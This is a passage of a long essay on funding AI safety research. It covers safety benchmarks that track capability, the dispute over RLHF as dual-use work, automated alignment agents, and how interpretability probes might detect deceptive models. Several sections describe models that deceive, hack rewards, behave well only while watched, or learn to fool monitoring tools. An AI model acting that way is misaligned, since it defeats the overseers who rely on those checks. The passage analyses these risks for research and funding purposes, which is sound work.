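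This is compatible with the low correlations for bias in the 2024 study, because bias tests often agree so little with one another that even a modest correlation with capability can be stronger. BBQ is again the clearest case. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

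They also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI judge, tended to rank models alike, and that format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than subject did. Some of the apparent overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from the way researchers write and mark the tests. The 2024 results for TruthfulQA fit this explanation. Its multiple-choice version had an 81.2 per cent correlation with capability. When models answered in their own words, the correlation was 32.8 per cent for truthfulness alone and 72.9 per cent when the score also required answers to be informative.

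The evidence is more limited for AI agents, which act through software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score had a 76 per cent correlation with results on the knowledge exam MMLU, while the share of harmless records that models correctly judged harmless had only a 16 per cent correlation with MMLU results. The headline score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

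Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. The correlation for harmless records was 85 per cent with their first nine models, but fell to 16 per cent once they had twenty. A new benchmark's capabilities correlation is therefore not very informative when it is calculated from only a handful of models.

Other recent work suggests that researchers can measure safety separately from capability if they set out to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty (whether a model says what it believes) from accuracy (whether its beliefs are true). Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at 87.3 per cent and honesty at −59.9 per cent. A test that combined the two could have shown progress while models trained with more compute lied more.

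Larger models don't reliably behave better under pressure either. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, in 904 scenarios where behaving well had a downside. Mistral's Large 3 came last, behind the company's Medium and Small models. But in the Qwen3 family, the 235-billion-parameter model did better than the versions with 14 and 32 billion. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on most others, possibly just because they were more capable.

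*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested that possibility on its own set of alignment evaluations. It removed the part of each score that capability could predict, then looked for a common factor in the remainder. One factor explained 28.8 per cent of the variance, compared with the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance, so those evaluations share something beyond measured capability. It could be a general tendency to behave well, but given what Desai and colleagues found about test formats, it could also come partly from similar ways of testing and grading.

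### Credit for gains that scaling would have brought

In a portfolio, these measurement problems can give an agenda credit for progress it didn't cause. Suppose a company replaces model D from the invented example with model E, and trains E using a technique from a safety agenda. The truthfulness score rises from 55 to 80. If E would have scored 70 without the technique, the agenda contributed ten of the 25 points. If the technique had done nothing, the score would still have risen by 15 points, and a funder who saw only the scores of D and E could credit the agenda with that gain.

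The removal test gives the right answer here only if the reviewer compares the portfolio without the agenda to what would have happened anyway, not to last year's models. When an agenda can join the portfolio just by being labeled "safety", nobody has to make that comparison. The portfolio argument then protects the agenda further, because when a critic says that the technique only made the model more capable, defenders reply that the field needs many approaches.

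A technique that raises the truthfulness score by making the model better at everything may even do harm, by leaving less time for other safety work. People disagree about whether training on human feedback is such a technique. MT-Bench scores can't resolve the disagreement, because they are higher for the kind of helpful answer that such training aims to produce.

Nobody has shown how often this affects funding, and Ren and colleagues don't document any grant won by relabelling capabilities work. Their figures describe benchmarks, and an agenda can have value even if its researchers chose a poor benchmark. A funder could require applicants to report how strongly their benchmark's scores correlate with general capabilities, but many agendas have no benchmark. For example, the study left out research on how models work internally and on detecting hidden backdoors because neither had well-established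 tests.

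## Capabilities research counted as safety research

Some research makes models both safer and more capable, so a funder couldn't tell from even a perfect benchmark whether a project was worth supporting. Differential progress improves safety more than capabilities. Safety and capability have no common unit, but a reviewer can compare them by asking how much sooner a project brings each one.

Suppose that a necessary safety method will be ready in seven years, and that systems dangerous enough to need it will arrive in eight. A project that brings the method forward by six weeks and the dangerous systems forward by two weeks adds four weeks to the one-year margin. If the project instead brought the method forward by two weeks and the systems forward by six, it would cut the margin by four weeks, even though its safety result was real.

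The calculation changes if the method is only one part of a plan. Suppose the plan needs two methods, one due in five years and the other in seven. A project that brings the first forward by a year doesn't make the plan ready any sooner. If the project also brings dangerous systems forward by a month, the margin shrinks by a month. So an impressive safety advance can leave everyone slightly worse off if it speeds up a method that wasn't delaying the plan.

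### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of training on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If the scores of two answers are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is usually

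1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score well with the reward model. The result is a model that follows instructions better and insults people less. It is also a better product, and revenue from it can pay for larger models.

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic put RLHF in a category it called "alignment capabilities", for new algorithms that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. It separated this from ordinary capabilities research, which it generally didn't publish, and from "alignment science", which tests whether the algorithms work. The company noted that people often debated whether RLHF "really" was safety research and wrote, "We believe that it was."

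Anthropic gave three reasons for counting RLHF as safety research: later methods, such as training on feedback from an AI system that follows written rules, would have been impossible without it; more honest models can help with alignment research; and other developers may invest more in alignment work if it makes models more valuable. Critics see that added commercial value as a drawback. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "differentially accelerate" safety work, but didn't estimate whether RLHF had done so.

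Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in more detail in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had wanted to work on harder methods, such as iterated amplification, but most researchers he talked to thought any training based on expensive human judgements was impractical. He developed the simple version partly to show they were wrong. He also thought it was hard to interest people in the ways RLHF might fail before anyone had built it.

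Christiano thought the harm was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought that holding it back would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

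One commenter replied that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and started a race between Google and Microsoft. They estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. They also argued that companies wouldn't have developed RLHF soon anyway, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

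Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. The commenter was counting AI investment broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the commenter estimated eight to sixteen. If half of that was due to RLHF, then RLHF brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks on the commenter's figures and by up to two on Christiano's. The commenter also worried that more companies had joined the race and might make regulation harder, an effect that is hard to measure in weeks.

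### What would have happened otherwise

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, the work did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a great deal even if somebody would have done it eventually. He added that if nobody else would have done it, the harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

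He is right that the dilemma fails, but his answer limits what a defender can claim. If a company would otherwise have developed RLHF two years later, the safety researchers can take credit only for what others did with the two extra years. They can't discount the harm because RLHF was coming anyway and also claim the whole benefit, which assumes that it wasn't.

| What would have happened otherwise | Assumption that favours a net benefit | Assumption that favours a net cost |
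|---|---|---|
| When companies would have adopted RLHF | About when it became commercially important | Much later |
| What they would have used in the meantime | Imitation of good answers, which sells nearly as well | Methods too unreliable for a mass-market chatbot |
| What safety researchers would have lost | An early start on harder methods | Little, because the harder methods needed larger models anyway |
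| What slower adoption would have done | Stored up progress for a sudden jump | Given everyone more time |

The evidence on the second row is mixed. Christiano relied on comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. These comparisons suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters replied that OpenAI might also have changed the data or other parts of the training. Ordinary test questions are also a poor guide to whether a company would be willing to release a chatbot, since that decision depends on how the chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it.

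Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to be a better test. The first commenter believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". But someone else thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

The best evidence on the third row comes from Christiano and counts against his own position. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did poorly even on GPT-3. He therefore found fairly compelling the objection that safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work at small scale.

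Nobody in the exchange estimated how many weeks of safety progress the early start had produced. If it produced six, RLHF was worthwhile by Christiano's figures, while by the commenter's the net effect was between a two-week gain and a two-week loss. Without an estimate, neither side can show that RLHF was differential progress. The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, practical work like this may solve much of the problem and make up for the lost time. If it is very hard, the benefit is marginal and the time is still lost.

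Christiano defended the original work on RLHF, but he didn't think improving the method was automatically alignment research. He wanted researchers to show that each new project would help with an important failure, which is a stricter standard than the one for calling work "alignment capabilities".

### Automating alignment research

Funders now face the same dispute over AI systems that do research. Such systems could multiply the effort put into alignment, but they could also speed up the capabilities work that makes alignment urgent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that already help to build their successors could help alignment researchers as much.

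Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published the most detailed test so far in August 2026, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave teams of AI agents one alignment failure at a time and asked them to train it out of a small open model. The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks);
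- obedience to instructions hidden in data the model is processing (prompt injection);
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violation of privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealment of uncertainty.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the result where the others could build on it. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

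(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't score well by improving one and neglecting another. A second AI system checked their code and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.

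The agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one or more of the failures. They had up to eight hours to produce an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

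The comparison between the agents and the human researchers isn't fair, and the study doesn't present it as fair. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which left more room for luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

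The effect on the models' general abilities matters more for differential progress. The study rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But the tests were small, so a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be chance. The trained models therefore look safer and, if anything, slightly less capable.

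### Whether the same tools speed up capabilities as much

The training methods the agents proposed may be differential progress even if the agents themselves are not. The agents read papers, proposed methods and tried to raise a score, and very little in that procedure is specific to safety. Given a mathematics benchmark instead of the deception benchmark, the same system would be doing capabilities research. Anthropic has released the system's code for anyone to use. Chen and colleagues didn't test the system on a capability target, but a funder could pay for that comparison using the same small models and budget.

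Anthropic's own figures show that its models are already speeding up other AI development. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging by May 2026. In a standard exercise, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. It made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The company cautions that real training would speed up by much less.

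The same document also reports a safety result, on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost by not training on correct answers. Claude-based agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The safety and capabilities results are measured in different units, so they can't show which kind of research benefits more.

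It is also unclear how much faster Anthropic's research is going overall. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would with none. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of the company's risk reports in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and also warned that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It added that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before anyone fully automates it.

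Capabilities may well benefit more than alignment. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, and left out problems such as supervising a system whose work people can't check. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour.

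Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally could still do harm. Suppose alignment needs six more years of work at today's pace and dangerous systems are eight years away, leaving a margin of two years. If AI tools triple the speed of both, the margin falls to eight months. If one of alignment's six years consists of work that can't go any faster, such as long experiments or human review, alignment and dangerous systems will both take 2.67 years, leaving no margin. Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, which is a mild form of this problem.

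Jan Leike defended automated alignment research in 2022, when he was at OpenAI, with much the same argument that Christiano used for RLHF. He accepted that a system able to help with alignment might speed up AI research even more. But he thought AI research would be well on the way to automation by then, so building the alignment assistant wouldn't change the overall pace. His critics replied that this doesn't explain why the outcome would be safe. The argument is stronger now that companies are automating their research, but it only supports using the tools for alignment, not spending safety money to make them better at research in general.

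The company then chooses how much of the automated labour goes to alignment and how long to wait for the results. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research could keep up. It expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks stopping alone would achieve much less.

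### The charge that safety research gives cover

Some critics think safety research can speed up capabilities even when it makes no technical contribution to them, by making the companies that fund it look responsible. In January 2023, Lightcone was closing a Berkeley office it had run for people working on existential risk. One of the organisers wrote, in messages later published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, that a substantial fraction of people doing alignment research were really trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". That summer, a critic of interpretability quoted the passage and said he felt that part of safety research exists to legitimise capabilities research at the big laboratories.

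Both presented this as an impression, without a count. A reader replied to the Lightcone post that most of the field seemed to be just trying to make progress, and that most of those who weren't were open about it. The charge is also stronger than it needs to be, because a company could benefit from the reputation of safety research even if the researchers cared only about the results. Showing that this happens would require evidence that regulators, recruits or customers gave a company more freedom because of its safety research. That evidence would be hard to collect but more useful than guesses about what researchers want.

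The companies mainly reply that serious safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones available. Anthropic made this argument in 2023, while accepting that such research could speed up dangerous technology. It said that the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that methods such as debate work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how safety changes with scale. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can provide convincing evidence.

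Only some safety projects need a frontier model. Chen and colleagues did most of their work on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those at the frontier. Studying a frontier model also doesn't require selling it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research rather than release it, then began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Critics can therefore ask a company that says it needs a frontier model for safety which experiments require one, and whether any of them require releasing it.

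Relabelling differs from dual use, in which the work contributes to both safety and capabilities. A team relabels its work if it would run the same experiments for a product and changes only the description. Both sides treat RLHF as dual use, because even its critics mostly object to the capabilities gains that come with its safety benefits. Interpretability may become another case. Its critics say that research on a circuit called the induction head has already led to better model designs. They also cite a paper that sped models up with a technique much like one that interpretability researchers use to read a model's intermediate guesses. But that paper didn't cite the interpretability work, so it shows that the two fields can arrive at similar methods, not that one sped up the other.

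### Would a product team pay for it anyway?

A reviewer who can't estimate weeks gained and lost can still ask whether a product team would fund the project anyway and, if so, what the safety funding adds. An applicant can give several acceptable answers. The grant might get the work done sooner, in which case its value is what others will do with the extra time. It might pay for publishing results that a company would keep to itself. Or it might change the work's goal, for example to an error rate far lower than any customer would demand.

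In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The process used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic described it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. A company that sells models has an obvious reason to pay for research that produces such a saving. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A product team might have less reason to run that test, but a safety grant could pay for it.

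A product team's refusal to fund a project isn't enough to justify a grant either, since product teams also turn down useless work. And a project they would fund today may be one they wouldn't have funded when it began, as Christiano says of RLHF. But the hypothetical applicant who wants to improve human ratings should still have to explain why the project needs safety money, because any company that trains on ratings would like them to be cleaner and will probably pay for it. The applicant would have a better case if the project concentrated on answers that raters approve of but can't check, because the company's customers can't check them either and are unlikely to complain.

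## Asking for a written theory of impact

An applicant could give that explanation in a theory of impact, written before the funder decides and specific enough for a reviewer to dispute. It should cover six things:

- the difficulty the work addresses, and the circumstances in which that difficulty wouldn't arise;
- the assumptions that must hold for the method to work;
- the steps from a research result to lower risk, including who has to act on the result;
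- what other projects must supply, and who is working on them;
- how much the work would speed up capabilities;
- the best alternative use of the money, which may be a different method for the same difficulty.

A page or two is enough. Applicants should write out the steps because several likely steps can add up to an unlikely plan. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has a 33 per cent chance.

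An applicant can fill in a "theory of change" box and still leave a reviewer's question unanswered. Arb Research has an entry for improving human ratings, which the hypothetical applicant wants to do. Its stated theory is that a better signal from the raters will produce more robustly aligned models. The compilers also list the agenda among those that would help with a superintelligent system that fools its supervisors, but they don't explain how cleaner ratings would help when the system knows what raters like. If the entry had a line for assumptions, the compilers would have had to write that raters can recognise a bad answer when they see one.

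### Twenty theories for one agenda

Interpretability is a good test case because researchers have argued in public for years about how it would help to detect deception. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2022), then working on interpretability at Anthropic, gathered 19 arguments he had heard for the research and added a twentieth. In some of the theories, developers check a finished model for hidden aims before releasing it. In others, regulators write better rules because they can inspect models, or people learn what a model has discovered without letting it act. One entry is the question of whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding how black boxes work. A small discussion group rated the theories and ranked speeding up other alignment research first and checking models for deception second.

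Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed almost all of them in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023). He thought that other methods would usually reach the same goals more directly. On deception, he challenged several assumptions:

- Researchers can learn something about deception by working out how arbitrary parts of a model function. One well-known study traced how a small model picks the right name to finish a sentence, and Segerie couldn't see how that would help.
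- Dangerous aims show up as dangerous components. An internal signal that responds to guns may belong to a model that plans violence or to one that merely recognises weapons.
- A deceptive model has a plan to deceive that someone could find. It might behave well only because that pays while people are watching, and make no plan until an opportunity comes.

Segerie also complained that interpretability researchers pursue too many goals at once instead of optimising for each one separately. The goal affects how an experiment should be designed. A team that wants to certify models before release has to measure how often its method misses something in a large model, but one striking example, perhaps from a small model, is enough to show the public how poorly anyone understands AI.

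Supporters could reply that twenty theories make the agenda robust, since only one has to come true. Nanda later made a similar argument, that it is better to have several theories in mind than to reason backwards from a single "specific and fragile theory of change". This portfolio argument within one agenda is weaker if the theories share a condition, and most of those on the list require researchers to understand large models much better than they do now. If there is only a 10 per cent chance of that, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the theories that depend on it will come true.

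Segerie didn't see how interpretability work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI reduced risk more than other things their researchers could do, and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, described interpretability as a bet on new tools that other alignment methods could use. In debate, for example, an AI system might criticise its opponent's internal reasoning as well as its arguments. Shah didn't try hard to work backwards from such uses to current projects, because he thought nobody could predict which tools would exist after years of further work. He preferred to try interpretability on practical tasks, where researchers will fail if they have misunderstood the model.

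Shah also pointed out that two of the objections, that the research could speed up capabilities and that a model could learn to trick the tools, apply to any method for building aligned models. This directly answers the criticism, so it isn't shielding. But it isn't the plan Segerie wanted, because it leaves out how likely the tools are and what the same researchers could achieve with other methods.

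Segerie made a portfolio argument too. He reported that 14 of 16 final projects at a training programme in June 2023 were on interpretability, and that interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as other technical ones. Given the uncertainty, he thought it safer to spread people across several research areas. This is a fair use of the argument, because he was criticising how a whole group of newcomers had divided its effort. But he said he wouldn't argue much for the alternatives he recommended, such as technical work to support regulation. He also claimed that two makers of educational videos had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined, without setting out how they had done so. A funder who asks interpretability researchers for a written theory of impact should ask for one for these alternatives as well.

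### From a reliable detector to one layer among several

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) responded to the common argument, which Nanda had once accepted, that interpretability offers a path to highly reliable safeguards because a clever deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team by 2025, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

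He now thought that interpretability also failed to meet the standard that the argument set for other methods. Its best tools make errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they haven't missed it. He doubted that any current line of research would produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, by which he tentatively meant safeguards with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought interpretability should be one layer in "an overall portfolio of defences". The other layers include reading a model's written reasoning, looking for inconsistencies between copies of the model that can't communicate, and setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions.

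In some respects this narrower claim is better specified than the old one. Nanda names the other layers and ranks them, since he would probably choose monitoring of written reasoning over interpretability for the first very powerful systems. He also says interpretability would add evidence whose errors are less correlated with those of the other methods.

The new role is also less demanding. *Impact stories for model internals*, a 2023 exercise for interpretability researchers, asks how much of a model they would have to explain for their plan to work. A crude method can be useful if it finds a dangerous ability, but researchers who want to show that a model has none must be extremely thorough. A detector can therefore leave much of the model unexplained if it only raises alarms, but not if it is used to clear models for release. One commenter on Nanda's 2025 post estimated that the best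 existing explanations account for 20 to 50 per cent of the small pieces of a model they were meant to cover.

But the narrower claim is also safer from criticism, because it doesn't specify how much the layer should catch. Almost no experiment could refute the claim that interpretability adds something, whereas one could refute the claim that it is 99.9 per cent reliable. In his summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin wrote that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Whether it would help with deception depends on what it misses, since the method could reach both figures and still miss every deceptive intention if those are especially hard to read.

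The removal test would make the claim easier to check. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 deceptive models, and an interpretability tool used alone would catch 50. If the tool catches half of the 20 that the tests miss, the total rises to 90. If it catches only models that the tests also catch, the total stays at 80. The tool's success rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so the applicant needs to predict its success rate on the models that the other methods miss.

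Nanda has since moved towards predictions of that kind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team, which had already cut back its work on sparse coding, was giving up on complete understanding of models. It would instead choose proxy tasks, which have measurable results on today's models and stand in for a particular safety goal. He drew on Anthropic's work with a model that could tell when people were testing it, in which a simple method of altering internal signals had worked better than complex ones. A critic can dispute whether success at a proxy task would carry over to the real goal.

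### Filling in the document

Nanda has also become enthusiastic about probes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called them a "really boring technique" that works. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal signals. The table shows what an applicant might write about an invented project that uses probes to detect deception, and what a reviewer might ask.

| Part of the theory | The applicant's answer | The reviewer's question |
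|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Models that behave well only because they know people are watching | Would a probe notice a model that has not yet planned anything? |
| Assumptions | A model's signals differ when it deceives, and nobody trains it to satisfy the probe | Does the probe detect deception, or just the topic of deception? |
| Steps | Train probes on deliberately deceptive models, test them on models from another team, run them before a release, and have staff investigate every alarm | Which developer has agreed to delay a release after an alarm? |
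| Other work | Realistic deceptive models, behavioural tests, and a way to correct a model that fails | Who is supplying each of these? |
| Capabilities | Little effect from the probes, perhaps more from what the team learns about how models store information | Which findings would the team keep private? |
| Best alternative | Monitoring the model's written reasoning | Why not pay for that first? |

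Nanda's discussion group in 2022 disagreed about the second assumption. Nanda thought that even a model very skilled at deception might be easy to catch by inspecting its internals, because it gets no feedback on how people interpret them. But if developers trained a model to satisfy the tool, he expected the training to break the tool. Others saw more promise in training with it, since that might steer a model away from deception before it became skilled enough to evade detection. If an applicant states whether the project would use the tool for detection or for training, the reviewer can tell which of these arguments applies.

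The steps after a probe raises an alarm are easy to forget. Suppose a probe monitors a million answers a day, of which ten are deceptive. If it catches five of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, staff will face about 10,000 alarms a day, and only one in 2,000 will be real. Even a correct alarm may not prevent harm. One commenter on Nanda's 2025 post doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive, and added that such evidence does little to help people safely use a model they know is scheming. And if a careful company withholds its model, a less careful one might release something similar.

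The choice between probes and written reasoning depends on whether that reasoning stays readable. Segerie gave a 60 per cent chance to the hypothesis that dangerous models will do their important thinking in mostly understandable English, while the researcher who had proposed it gave 20 per cent. Suppose that probes would catch an extra 30 per cent of deceptive models if the reasoning becomes unreadable, but only an extra 5 per cent if it stays readable, because monitors would already have caught most of them. The expected gain is then 15 per cent on Segerie's estimate and 25 per cent on the other. The 5 and 30 per cent figures are invented, but they show how two people could turn a general argument about interpretability into one about a particular forecast.

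### What funders ask for now

Some funders start the theory of impact themselves. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in 21 technical areas. In its guide to them, Open Philanthropy (2025) gave its reasons for each area it described, the required and preferred criteria for projects, and suitable examples. It marked some topics as favourites and warned that others would face a high bar.

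Several of the criteria are strict enough to rule out a weak proposal. In the area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, applicants had to study cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Open Philanthropy excluded cases where the model is merely confused, because it expected such failures to fade as models became more capable. This makes it harder for applicants to claim credit for gains that scaling would have brought anyway. In the area on making models forget dangerous facts, an opposing team gets the model's weights and some of the deleted facts and tries by any means to recover the rest, so a method that only stops the model from mentioning those facts would fail.

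These criteria describe a good experiment. They don't cover what other projects must supply after the experiment succeeds, or whether the money would do more elsewhere. Those may be questions for the funder, which sees more of the field than an applicant does. But Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew and were not a list of the most important ones.

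The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, appears to do much of this reasoning internally. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a research placement with the funder's technical safety team that includes writing up grant investigations, drafting parts of future calls, and working with outside experts to assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. For an AI governance call that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving first asked for short expressions of interest on listed subjects, though it would consider exceptional proposals on others.

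Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) comes closest to the questions in the table. It sets out the philanthropy's research priorities, which include what evidence would justify relying on a deception detector when deciding whether to deploy a model, how critics should stress-test that evidence, and what would falsify the claim that the detector is reliable enough. Schmidt Sciences also asks about the best alternative, namely when methods that act on a model's internals have an advantage over ordinary training. These are research topics, but a funder could go further and require every applicant who offers a detector to answer them.

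A company can state the assumptions behind a whole programme. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety for artificial general intelligence lists five: development continues within the current paradigm, AI can exceed human ability, nobody knows how soon powerful systems will arrive, AI may speed up its own development, and capabilities don't make large, sudden jumps that the inputs can't explain. The last assumption contradicts Soares's hypothesis of a sharp left turn, so anyone who expects that turn can see which parts of the programme to distrust.

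Arb Research gives no grants, but it asks for more than most funders do. Its entries can record the general approach and standing critiques, as well as a theory of change, a target case and a list of difficulties. The critiques are especially useful because a reviewer can ask an applicant to answer them. The entries have no regular place for effects on capabilities or for what an agenda needs from other agendas.

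### The charge that funders judge by intuition

In June 2025, the head of an AI policy advocacy group accused five large funders of judging most governance grants informally, without scoring them against written criteria. Several of them had turned his group down, so he had a grievance. He wanted each funder to publish its criteria and give points for each one. He had done this when assessing services for homeless people, where a rehousing project could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had pledged. Under his proposal, grantmakers could overrule the total if they explained why in writing.

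He sent the funders a draft, and several people offered factual corrections that he didn't think affected his main criticism. He also reported objections from three grantmakers. One worried that advocacy groups with a target for meetings in Congress would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Another, at the Long-Term Future Fund, said that no functional fund had formal criteria and that his own deliberately employed managers with different principles. The third had once favoured estimating how much each grant would reduce the chance of catastrophe, in millionths, but had come to think this was too hard to get right.

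The second objection is wrong as stated, since many foundations publish scoring rules. The other two are reasonable. The critic answers the first by saying that a funder can add a score for the quality of the meetings, but this works only if someone can judge that quality. His evidence is also limited, consisting mostly of short rejection letters and conversations. A funder that sends a short letter may still have made a long assessment. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for governance grants, including the applicant's theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each proposal from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold.

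The applicant still couldn't tell where his proposal had failed, because a list of criteria and an average score of 2.4 don't show which step the reviewers doubted. With a written theory of impact, they could have marked that step, even in a two-line rejection, and he could have disputed their view or changed his plan. This criticism was about governance grants, so it doesn't show how the same funders treat technical alignment research.

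Reviewers' limited time is a more practical obstacle. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can vet the opportunities. A long form for every applicant would make this shortage worse, but a two-page theory might save time because the reviewer wouldn't have to reconstruct the argument from a research plan.

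### Long shots and curiosity

Open Philanthropy had a principled reason for not demanding a full written case. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, described its approach as "hits-based giving", which meant funding projects more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the successes would be valuable enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries. Karnofsky didn't expect Open Philanthropy to be able to justify every decision fully in writing. He feared that staff thinking ahead to the public write-up would avoid good grants that were hard to explain.

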